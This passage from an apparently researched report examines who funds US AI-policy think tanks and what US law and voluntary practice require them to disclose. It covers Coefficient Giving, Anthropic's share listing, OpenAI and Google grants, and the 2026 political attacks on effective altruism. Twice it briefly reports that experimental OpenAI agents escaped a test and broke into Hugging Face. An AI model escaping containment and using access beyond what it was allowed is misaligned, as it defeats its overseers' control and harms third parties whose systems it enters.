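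Shultz objects to the listing because it gives effective altruists much more money. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, fears almost the reverse, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them. Both could be right, since a movement can gain influence over policy while becoming less willing to use it against the companies that made its donors rich.

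Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Alexander Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". This is accurate so far, because most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook. But if Anthropic employees give through one of Coefficient's funds, an institute may well list only Coefficient as the donor. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations. As stated, that rule would presumably exclude a grant from Anthropic's own fund, but it would not exclude a Coefficient grant funded by Anthropic employees.

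The OpenAI Foundation, the other main channel, has its own ties to Coefficient. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI against disease, and Berger said the two organizations overlap in several areas, including what the foundation calls AI resilience.

### Forecasts and the gifts made so far

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be $37 billion a year, which Berger and others round up to about $40 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a lower Forbes figure of roughly $300 billion over several years.

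The $37 billion depends on several things going right. OpenAI had not yet listed when Anthropic did. Share prices have to hold up, and donors have to keep promises that are partly revocable and spend unusually fast. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate the same fortune would yield $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds, where many employees are likely to put their shares, have no minimum payout.

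Ransohoff's asset figure looks less far-fetched now than it did in May. TechCrunch valued Anthropic's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion when the stock traded near $95. At the offer price, they would be worth about $136 billion. With the founders' $112 billion, Anthropic alone would account for about $248 billion, two-thirds of Ransohoff's total. But each $1 drop in the share price would cut that sum by about $3 billion.

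None of these forecasts is specifically for AI safety. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicted tens of billions of dollars for the movement, whose causes range from bed nets to shrimp welfare. If 1% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million, close to the estimate of what Coefficient gave it in 2025. At 10%, the new donors would give about nine times as much as Coefficient did. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these percentages, and only part of either amount would reach Washington.

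The early gifts suggest that the donors' interests vary. A campaign among AI workers raised $2.3 million for farm animal charities, according to Fortune. Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first recipients included a food bank and the firefighters' toy programme. It has committed another $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on work, and that money could easily go to economic policy institutes. Anthropic's largest known policy gift of the year, $40 million, went to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. No gift to a Washington think tank from the Public Benefit Fund, or from employees made rich by the listing, appears to be public yet.

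Most of the money won't be available until 2027. Employees face a lockup of up to 180 days, which would end around 17 May at the latest. The founders may have to wait a full year to sell most of their shares. IAPS's grant from Coefficient runs out around April, so new donors could become available around the time it needs them. Their donations would make IAPS less dependent on Coefficient, but it would then rely on people whose wealth depends on Anthropic.

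*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues more broadly that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the stock market value of the companies under scrutiny. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate after AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. The argument is too strong for that grant, since the money presumably came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but it is much more plausible for grants in 2028. A fall in AI share prices would then cut the budgets of the companies' critics while giving the companies a reason to take more risks.

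### The donors side by side

| Donor | Financial interest in AI rules | Terms of its grants | What it publishes | Policies it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Indirect; its main donors gave away their Anthropic shares | Mostly general support or broad programme grants, often for several years | Most grants, with amounts | More safeguards on advanced AI |
| OpenAI | Direct | Six-month projects linked to its own proposals | Recipients and the total | Wider sharing of AI's gains; it backs super PACs that oppose state rules |
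| Google | Direct, with a reported stake in Anthropic | Not public for think tanks | Names of its policy team's largest recipients | Hard to infer from such a mixed list |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Shares in Anthropic | Not yet known | Up to each donor | Varied; the company itself backs AI safeguards |

The companies look worse on both financial interest and openness. OpenAI and Google will gain or lose money directly from the rules their grantees discuss, which hasn't been true of Moskovitz and Tuna personally since early 2025. Good Ventures' records make it possible to estimate how far CNAS depends on Coefficient, but nobody could do the same for Google.

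But Coefficient has more power over individual institutes, because its grants are larger, last longer, and sometimes pay for most of an institute's work. IAPS could close if Coefficient withdrew its funding, whereas losing Google's money would only be an annoyance for CNAS. Critics of EA funding are therefore right to worry about concentration, though they often mistakenly call the money corporate.

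### Would a shareholder gain from strict rules?

Critics argue that people with a stake in Anthropic have a reason to fund calls for regulation, because strict rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors. The usual reply is that the same rules would bind Anthropic too. That is true, but a rule that costs a company money can still leave its owners better off if it costs competitors more.

Suppose Anthropic's value is its share of the AI market multiplied by the value of the whole market. If a rule makes the market worth 10% less, Anthropic's owners gain only if its share grows by more than a ninth, say from 30% to above 33.3%. If a rule halves the market's value, Anthropic's share would have to more than double. Shareholders could plausibly profit from mild rules that shift business towards Anthropic, but they would almost certainly lose from severe ones.

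Mild rules of that sort do exist. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will let outside evaluators work on its premises regardless of what its rivals do, but it wants other measures to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry. A law requiring every developer to admit evaluators would cost Anthropic little extra, since it has already decided to pay for them. Controls on chip exports to China also hold back Chinese competitors, though they help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

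Strict limits on how AI companies develop new models would be different. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A ban on that work, or a general pause, would undermine what investors have paid for, and no plausible gain in market share would make up for it.

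OpenAI's conduct also counts against the simple version of the critics' argument. If regulation reliably protected large AI companies from small ones, OpenAI should want it about as much as Anthropic does. Instead it has backed super PACs that fight state rules. A critic could answer that OpenAI objects more to fifty sets of state rules than to one federal law, or that Anthropic's reputation for caution is a stronger selling point in a regulated market. Either could be true, but then the argument depends on the particular rule and company, and knowing that someone owns a stake in an AI company is not enough to predict which rules they will want.

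This suggests a test for institutes whose future donors own Anthropic shares. If they recommended only reporting and testing duties that Anthropic already meets, and avoided any limit on training, their work would fit the donors' financial interest suspiciously well. PauseAI US, which wants the policy most costly to Anthropic, gets no money from Coefficient, and its director thinks Anthropic's interests are the reason. The director may be right, but Coefficient's staff may simply think a campaign for a pause would fail, and Moskovitz himself has said that Anthropic and its rivals should all slow down.

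## What must be disclosed, and what institutes disclose by choice

Checking whether an institute's recommendations suit its donors' shareholdings requires knowing who the donors are, but no US law makes a think tank name them all. Tax, lobbying, foreign-agent and congressional rules each reveal only part of an institute's funding.

### What tax returns show

A think tank with 501(c)(3) status normally files a public Form 990 every year, which lists its income, spending, senior staff pay, lobbying costs and grants to other organisations. It also reports its larger donors to the tax authorities, but it can legally remove their names from the public copy. An institute inside a larger body may not file its own return. CSET's money goes through Georgetown's accounts, and IAPS's has gone through those of Rethink Priorities.

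Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have to disclose much more. On Form 990-PF, a foundation must name its own large donors and list the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant. Good Ventures Foundation's form for the year to 30 June 2023 includes the general support for Horizon and $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a technology policy fellowship. It also lists $198,000 to Stanford for a biosecurity event for congressional staff, and $715,000 to an "Institute for Progress and Altruism" in Washington for policy research and advocacy. This is probably the legal name of the Institute for Progress, which doesn't present itself as part of effective altruism.

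These returns come out late. With the usual extension, a foundation whose fiscal year ends in June can file as late as the following May, so a grant made in July 2022 might not become public until May 2024. Foundations often state a grant's purpose only as "general support".

Foundations must list their grants, but companies don't have to. OpenAI chose to name the 14 projects it funded in August 2026, and Google chooses what to put on its yearly list. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company, so it won't file a foundation's return. Some wealthy donors also give through limited liability companies and voluntarily publish databases of their grants. Inside Philanthropy praises several of these databases but notes that outsiders can't tell whether they are complete. The same is true of part of Coefficient Giving's work, because Good Ventures' returns can't be used to check grants that other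 donors pay for.

A foundation's return could eventually show what happened to Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares. If Good Ventures was the nonprofit that received them in early 2025, they should appear among the gifts or investments on its return for the year to June 2025, unless it holds them through another entity. ProPublica's free collection of filings, *Good Ventures Foundation*, runs to 2024, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets.

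### Limits on lobbying and the lobbying register

A 501(c)(3) organisation may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, Congress lets most charities choose a fixed scale instead. A charity on the scale may use 20% of its first $500,000 of spending for lobbying and a falling share of the rest. The limit reaches its maximum of $1 million when total spending is $17 million. Rethink Priorities is large enough for the maximum to apply if it has chosen the scale, in which case the $45,049 it reported for lobbying in 2024 was less than a twentieth of its limit.

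Most think tank work doesn't count towards the limit on lobbying. The tax rules exclude nonpartisan research that sets out the facts fully, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. They also exclude advice that a congressional committee has requested in writing.

Private foundations face a heavy tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that lobbies. Good Ventures answered "No" on its tax return when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. The tax rule gives it a legal reason to prefer general support, besides any wish to leave institutes free.

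The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to advocacy groups and think tanks as well as companies. An organisation has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. It then files quarterly reports on its lobbyists, the issues they raised, the bodies they contacted and the cost. An institute that spreads its meetings among many researchers can stay off the register, whether or not it intends to. The reports don't show which donors paid for an institute's general budget.

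Unlike the tax limits, the Act covers attempts to influence executive orders, but it exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. RAND, which worked on President Biden's 2023 order, has said that it gave technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. If that is accurate, the exemption probably covered much of that work, including any draft provisions that officials had requested.

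### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the US as agents of a foreign government, political party, company or individual. Registered agents must disclose their contacts with officials, their payments and the material they distribute. Political work includes trying to influence US policy through officials or the public. Think tanks do much of this work, so whether one must register depends mainly on whether it is acting as a foreign agent.

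A foreign grant alone doesn't determine whether the Foreign Agents Registration Act covers an institute. The Act covers someone who acts at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal, or of an intermediary that a foreign principal mostly controls or finances. In the letter about GovAI, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz quoted the words about financing but left out the intermediary, which made foreign funding sound sufficient by itself.

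The Act exempts purely academic or scientific work, but the Justice Department doesn't apply that exemption to people who also engage in political activities. Some agents of foreign companies and individuals can register as lobbyists instead, which requires less disclosure. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less militarised foreign policy, wants the department to give clearer guidance. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* argues that the Act's vague wording has let politicians use it against nonprofits.

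None of this applies to an American donor. Even if Good Ventures dictated every line of a paper, the institute would not have to register under FARA.

### What witnesses must tell the House

The House asks witnesses about some of the money behind their institutes. Its Truth in Testimony rule applies to anyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that these witnesses must submit a CV and disclose three things:

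- Federal grants and contracts related to the hearing, with the source and amount of each.
- Payments from foreign governments related to the hearing, with the amount and the country.
- Any role as a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The first two cover the past 36 months and include money that went to any organisation the witness represents. The committee must publish the disclosures by the day after the witness appears. The Foreign Affairs Committee also asks about foreign government money that a witness is still negotiating.

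Witnesses do not have to disclose private funding. A CNAS researcher who testified about military AI would have to report a related grant from the Pentagon's AI office but could leave out funding from Coefficient Giving and Amazon. The question about fiduciary roles would presumably require Richard Fontaine to declare his positions at Anthropic if he testified about AI companies, but his researchers would not have to mention those positions.

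The Senate has no equivalent rule, so RAND's Jeff Alstott broke no disclosure rule in September 2023 when his statement to a Senate subcommittee didn't mention Open Philanthropy. The House rule wouldn't have required him to mention it either.

Even the House rule doesn't work well. According to the Quincy Institute, many witnesses ignore it, and they can avoid some questions by testifying in a personal capacity. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined forms from three committees and concluded that the rule misses some potential foreign conflicts. Some witnesses disclose more than they must. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified about a Pentagon drone programme, he disclosed that his institute received money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics.

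### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that would make nonprofits disclose more, mostly about foreign money. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability* (2026) describes four that the committee approved in July 2026, two of which could affect think tanks that work on AI.

The Foreign Funding Transparency Act would make tax-exempt organisations report the total they receive from foreign nationals, with a separate line for countries such as China and Russia. They would report these amounts on their annual tax returns (EY, 2026). The bill passed the committee by 23 votes to 18, on party lines according to the accounting firm PwC. An institute with a grant from Macroscopic Ventures, the Swiss funder of AI safety work, might have to include that money in its total but would not have to name the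 donor.

The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act would require fiscal sponsors such as Rethink Priorities to disclose the people, dates, money and activities involved in certain projects. Of the four bills, this would be the most useful to an outsider trying to separate IAPS's finances from those of its parent, at least until IAPS becomes independent.

The committee reported the foreign funding bill to the full House on 27 August 2026, the latest step recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026). PwC had advised nonprofits to prepare for more oversight "even if enactment is unlikely this year". The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

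An older proposal targets think tanks more directly. Lance Gooden's bill would require think tanks and nonprofits to disclose gifts above $10,000 from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office's *Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*. The Washington Examiner's *Lance Gooden sponsors bill demanding transparency in think tanks funded by China* reports that the Treasury would publish the information in a searchable database. The last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025) is the bill's referral to committee on 12 June 2025, the day Gooden introduced it.

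None of these bills would make an institute disclose a grant from Good Ventures or a gift from an Anthropic employee who is a US citizen. The Quincy Institute's own proposal would go further by requiring policy nonprofits to name corporate and government donors that give more than $10,000. That would cover OpenAI and Google, but not American foundations or individuals. In 2020 the State Department asked think tanks that wanted to engage with it to disclose their foreign government funding online. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023 without explanation.

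### What institutes publish by choice

Voluntary disclosure is less common in the US than in much of the world. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) describes a survey in which 35% of responding North American institutes disclosed their funders, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The figures exclude institutes that didn't respond, so the true rates could differ, but the gap is large.

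The most detailed lists give exact amounts. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank that works on subjects such as immigration and climate, updates its list every month. For each contribution of $10,000 or more, it gives the amount, the start and end dates and usually the department that receives the money. CNAS, CSET and CSIS give ranges instead, as does Brookings (2026), which updates its list twice a year. Brookings says it publishes the list because of the House witness rule, but the list includes many private donors whom the rule doesn't cover. In the second half of 2025, Google's charitable arm and Amazon each gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999.

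Institutes also differ on anonymous gifts. Brookings refuses anonymity to companies and governments but considers requests from individuals and nonprofits case by case. Niskanen says it knows the identity of every donor it lists as "Anonymous", but readers still have to trust its judgement about conflicts of interest.

The American Enterprise Institute doesn't publish its donors. Its August 2026 grant from OpenAI is public because OpenAI announced it. The Quincy Institute noticed that a moderator at one AEI event thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. The America First Policy Institute doesn't name its donors either, so outsiders can't check what it told Quincy's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, that it takes no money from companies, governments or foreign entities.

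The funding notes in RAND's recent AI reports are valuable even without amounts because they reach everyone who reads the reports, while a donor list is most useful to someone already investigating an institute. Rules on independence are harder to assess. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control, but readers can't see whether a donor phoned or a researcher decided to avoid a subject. A rule about drafts, such as a promise to name any donor who saw a report before publication, would be easier to check.

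Outside posts get less attention than grants. CSET keeps its staff's declarations of interest private, and CNAS's public statement on independence has no rule on its leaders' other roles. Such posts are common in Washington. When Quincy wrote its study, Lockheed Martin's chief executive sat on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Fontaine's case is the reverse, since he runs a think tank and helps to oversee a company.

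### Coefficient Giving's rules on grants and relationships

Coefficient Giving publishes more about its grants than any company that funds these institutes. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises database entries for the "vast majority" of them, usually within a few months. It makes exceptions in rare cases where publicity could endanger a grantee, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. The reference to sensitive environments is probably mainly about repressive countries, but it could also cover a Washington institute that feared political attacks.

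Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants have become shorter over the years. Its 2019 write-up of the CSET grant discussed what might go wrong, but by then it had already stopped writing in detail about every grant. It also began to avoid the word "transparency", which it thought had "too strong a connotation of comprehensiveness". In mid-2025 it stopped producing even the short page that most grants had received. Grantees could sometimes review those pages before publication, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, so the descriptions may not be fully independent.

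The number of unpublished grants is unknown. Good Ventures must list its grants on its tax return even if Coefficient doesn't publish them, so comparing the return with Coefficient's database could identify possible omissions, such as the unexplained $10 million for RAND. A mismatch would not prove that Coefficient had withheld anything, because it groups some grants together and Good Ventures also funds work that Coefficient didn't recommend.

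Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires the staff who choose grants to list relationships that could affect their work, including those with relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and previous employers, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers recommend how to handle each conflict. In a mild case, the person may only have to tell the others who approve the grant. In a more serious one, an independent reviewer may assess it or the person may have to withdraw. Coefficient generally discourages its staff from sitting on grantees' boards, and it bars them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

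Under this policy, Caleb Watney would presumably have to list the Institute for Progress as a previous employer, but the policy doesn't say that he must withdraw from decisions about it. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) is stricter, since it bars directors, advisers and staff from any decision in which they have a conflict. Coefficient's approach lets it draw on the people who know an institute best, who in a small field have often worked there. But it relies on the lawyers and managers to recognise when those people have also become loyal to the institute.

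The public doesn't see these lists. Open Philanthropy used to include relationships in its public grant write-ups, but it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some of them seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. That concern is reasonable for a junior employee's friendships but much weaker for a senior official's former employer, which is usually public anyway.

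Coefficient Giving's leaders still disclose some ties voluntarily. In the organisation's March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger noted that his wife had joined MATS, a Coefficient grantee that trains AI safety researchers. He didn't explain there how Coefficient would handle future grants to MATS.

The public summary of the conflict policy covers Coefficient's "team members" but does not mention its donors, so it doesn't address the question critics ask most often, which is how Moskovitz's investments bear on grants. A short public statement from Good Ventures listing the AI shares it holds would do more to answer critics than further rules for staff.

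### How outside ratings work

The best-known rating of US think tanks is the Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker. It began in January 2025 with 50 institutes and covered 75 by March 2026. Each institute can get up to five stars:

1. One star if it publishes a donor list.
2. One if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more.
3. One if it updates the list every year.
4. Two if it gives exact amounts, or one if it uses at least four bands.

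CNAS and CSIS received four stars in the first edition of the Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker. Quincy also gave itself four, and disclosed in a note that it employs the tracker's authors. Eighteen of the 50 institutes received no stars because they revealed almost nothing about their donors. The 2026 update covered more institutes, and about 40% of them disclosed no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

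The stars rate how openly an institute publishes its donors, whoever they are. The tracker's dollar totals cover only foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. Quincy says it chose these three groups because of its interest in military policy, and lacked the resources to count foundations, individuals and most private industry. The totals therefore leave out Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. They also leave out AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because the contractor list consists of the 100 largest defence companies and nine additions. Palantir and IBM are among the additions, so the totals include a little money from companies that sell AI.

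This leaves out a great deal at CNAS. Quincy counted $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, the second-highest total among institutes that name their donors. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to CNAS averages about $1.7 million a year, so it probably gave more than all the contractors together. The contractors' true total could be higher, because Quincy counts only the minimum of each donation band.

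Compilations of tax returns have the opposite gap, because foundations have to list their grants but defence contractors and governments file no such returns. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* finds $12.2 million in grants to CNAS from 32 funders between 2019 and 2024, with Good Ventures the largest. Comparing Coefficient's money with Northrop Grumman's requires CNAS's own list, which gives amounts only in bands.

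The star system also gives the same score to donor lists that withhold very different information. The Niskanen Center's current list would earn four stars on the system's questions, the same as CNAS's, though Niskanen gives exact amounts but includes anonymous donors, while CNAS names its donors but gives only a range for each amount. Transparify, an older rating, also applied one disclosure standard to every think tank regardless of who funded it, but it last updated its scores in 2018.

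### Following a $10.5 million gift to RAND

Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 has four entries for RAND, all for "general support", of $5.5 million, $10 million, $666,667 and $10.5 million. The last matches the discretionary gift that Open Philanthropy dated October 2023, and is a good test of how far an outsider can trace the money.

The return identifies the payer, the recipient and the amount. The foundation's year ended on 30 June, so Good Ventures had paid or at least approved the gift some months before October. RAND probably knew about the money before Alstott testified in September and before President Biden signed the executive order on AI at the end of October. If so, Good Ventures had committed $16 million to RAND's work on emerging technology by the middle of 2023, rather than only the $5.5 million from April. This doesn't show that the gift paid for RAND's help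 with the order, but it means that award dates on the funder's pages don't reliably indicate when an institute knew it had the money.

Unlike the return, Open Philanthropy's page for the October gift identifies Jason Matheny as the person who decided how to spend the money and lists the four programmes he chose. Good Ventures' page for a later gift to the same four programmes also names the official who recommended it, Luke Muehlhauser. Neither page shows how much each programme received.

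The next place to look is the institute's donor list, which in CNAS's case confirms the funding relationship but doesn't help to trace a particular payment. According to Grantable, Good Ventures made two payments to CNAS in 2023 and 2024, totalling $3,452,529. That is almost exactly two-thirds of the $5,149,398 that Open Philanthropy's pages give for a three-year grant, so the payments were probably two of three yearly instalments. CNAS's list for the year to September 2025 includes Coefficient but gives the amount only as $500,000 or more.

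When a report from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center names Good Ventures in its funding note, a reader can reasonably conclude that Good Ventures helped to pay for the report, but cannot tell whether the money came from the $10.5 million, the $6 million gift to the centre in August 2024 or another award. RAND's accountants may know, or the money may have gone into a common pool. Scientists routinely print the number of the government grant that paid for a paper, and RAND could do the same for its private gifts.

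Funding is even harder to trace when the work never becomes a report. The training programme's main output is the people it trains, and the research fund can pay for briefings and memos that don't say who funded them.

### Following money through a donor-advised fund

The $6.5 million that Horizon received through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 is much harder to trace. The foundation manages donor-advised funds. Its Form 990 lists Horizon and the amount but not the account the money came from, and the public copy omits the names of the foundation's donors.

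No funder's page explains the $6.5 million, so an outsider can't trace it past the first step without help from Horizon or the donor. Good Ventures' return contains one small clue about whether Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money. A foundation must state whether it paid into a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advise, and Good Ventures answered "No" for the year beginning July 2022. The foundation therefore probably didn't supply the money that year, but it could have paid earlier, or the couple could have given the money personally.

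Even a very open institute's donor list can't always show who gave the money. Niskanen's list of July 2026 includes $3 million from Fidelity Charitable for criminal justice work and $1 million from the National Philanthropic Trust for general operations. Both charities manage donor-advised funds. With smaller entries from Fidelity and two other managers of such funds, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, these gifts total about $4.8 million. Gifts marked "Anonymous" total about $3.2 million. Some of the community foundation's money may be its own, but most of the $4.8 million probably came from people whom Niskanen could identify but readers of its list can't.

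In Quincy's scoring, an institute loses a star for an anonymous donor of $10,000, but Fidelity Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds, counts as a named donor. An institute could therefore improve its score without revealing anything more if its anonymous donors gave through such funds. To prevent this, raters could treat gifts from donor-advised funds as anonymous unless the institute also named the person who recommended the gift.

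Once Anthropic's employees start giving away their shares, an institute's donor list might show only Fidelity, Vanguard and Coefficient, without showing how much of the money came from those employees.

### Disclosure practices compared

The best public funding figures for IAPS, the Institute for Progress, GovAI and Horizon come from their funder and from tax returns. IAPS and Horizon have rules about whose money they refuse, but neither rule reveals who their donors are.

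The table compares larger institutes and includes Niskanen as an example of a more detailed donor list. The entries on anonymous gifts at CNAS and CSIS follow from their four-star ratings from Quincy in January 2025, because an institute that reports donations in bands can only get four stars if it lists no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. Quincy is also the source for the American Enterprise Institute and for RAND's limits on donors. A dash means the practice is unconfirmed.

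| Institute | Names donors | Gives amounts | Anonymous donors | Limits on donors | Outside interests of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | No | No | All unnamed | No foreign government money | — |
| Brookings | Twice a year | Bands, open above $2 million | Individuals and nonprofits, case by case | — | — |
| CNAS | Yearly | Bands, open above $500,000 | None of $10,000 or more | Foreign money for research and academic work only | No rule on leaders' posts in its public statement |
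| CSET | Yearly | Bands | — | — | Declared to managers; register not public |
| CSIS | Yearly | Bands | None of $10,000 or more | — | — |
| Niskanen Center | Monthly | Exact | Yes, if known to Niskanen | No unknown donors | — |
| RAND | In its published research | — | — | No money from companies that mainly supply the Pentagon | Training, screening and required disclosure |

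## The charge of a coordinated network, and the evidence on whether funding shapes findings

Outsiders can trace only part of the money behind AI policy work, and some critics believe the rest would reveal one coordinated campaign. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by donors including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

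Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, since Coefficient supplied about 70% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. But a few donors can pay for most of a field without directing it, and even an organised campaign would not prove that any think tank had changed its findings. Critics often treat concentrated funding, coordination and altered findings as a single charge, as Trump's officials and allies did in September 2026.

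### How the September campaign began

The attacks followed a summer of alarming news about AI. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the developer site Hugging Face. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and warned publicly that the labs were gambling with human survival. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for slower development.

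On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The Department of War posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", at about the same time. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 17 September the administration was running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

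*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls the department's post "seemingly unprompted". No EA organisation had obviously provoked the department that week, but the timing suggests that officials were responding to the AI executives, and that effective altruism was an easier target than Altman or Musk.

Forlini quoted Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside the September attacks, but Hegseth had made it seven months earlier. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his full text, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates it to 27 February. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism to "strong-arm"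 the military. He was attacking a supplier in a contract dispute, and his post is not evidence about think tanks.

A memo describing a network began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, and called the family and financial ties around the company "the Anthropic knot". It also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei. The memo was evidently meant to persuade Trump, since its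 author drafted it with him in mind.

### What the reports alleged, and what the documents establish

Conservative outlets turned the charge towards policy groups. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, published by Fox News on 15 September, Mizell (2026) reported that critics saw a coordinated "doomerism" campaign with ties to Moskovitz. Two days later, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge centred on Anthropic. In November 2025, the Examiner had already published investigations of Horizon's fellows in government offices and of a fellowship for journalists.

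Grant databases and tax returns confirm many funding ties of this kind. The word "allies" is harder to assess. An ally of Anthropic could be an investor, an employee's spouse or someone who merely shares the company's concerns, and only some of these people gain when a think tank recommends a rule that suits Anthropic. Moskovitz, for example, has given his shares away.

The most specific account came from a student publication at Stanford on 29 October. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given *Pacing the Frontier* organisational support, which the letter acknowledged. Wang used public records to connect both groups to effective altruism:

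- Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025.
- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, gave money on 22 April to a political action committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, a group financed mainly by Anthropic.
- Encode AI names its financial supporters on its website, and they include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

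These links are real, and readers of the open letter might well have wanted to know about them. Some of the others Wang cites are very weak. He mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed with FTX in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. He also writes that two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so the totals he cites must come from employees or a company political action committee.

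None of these records establishes premeditation. Wang would need a plan, a draft or a message from before 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, showing that the groups intended to use such an event. He documents that people who had worried about AI for years, some of whom knew each other, moved fast when something frightening happened, as environmental groups do after an oil spill. This is coordination of a kind, but it wasn't secret, since the open letter had named organisers.

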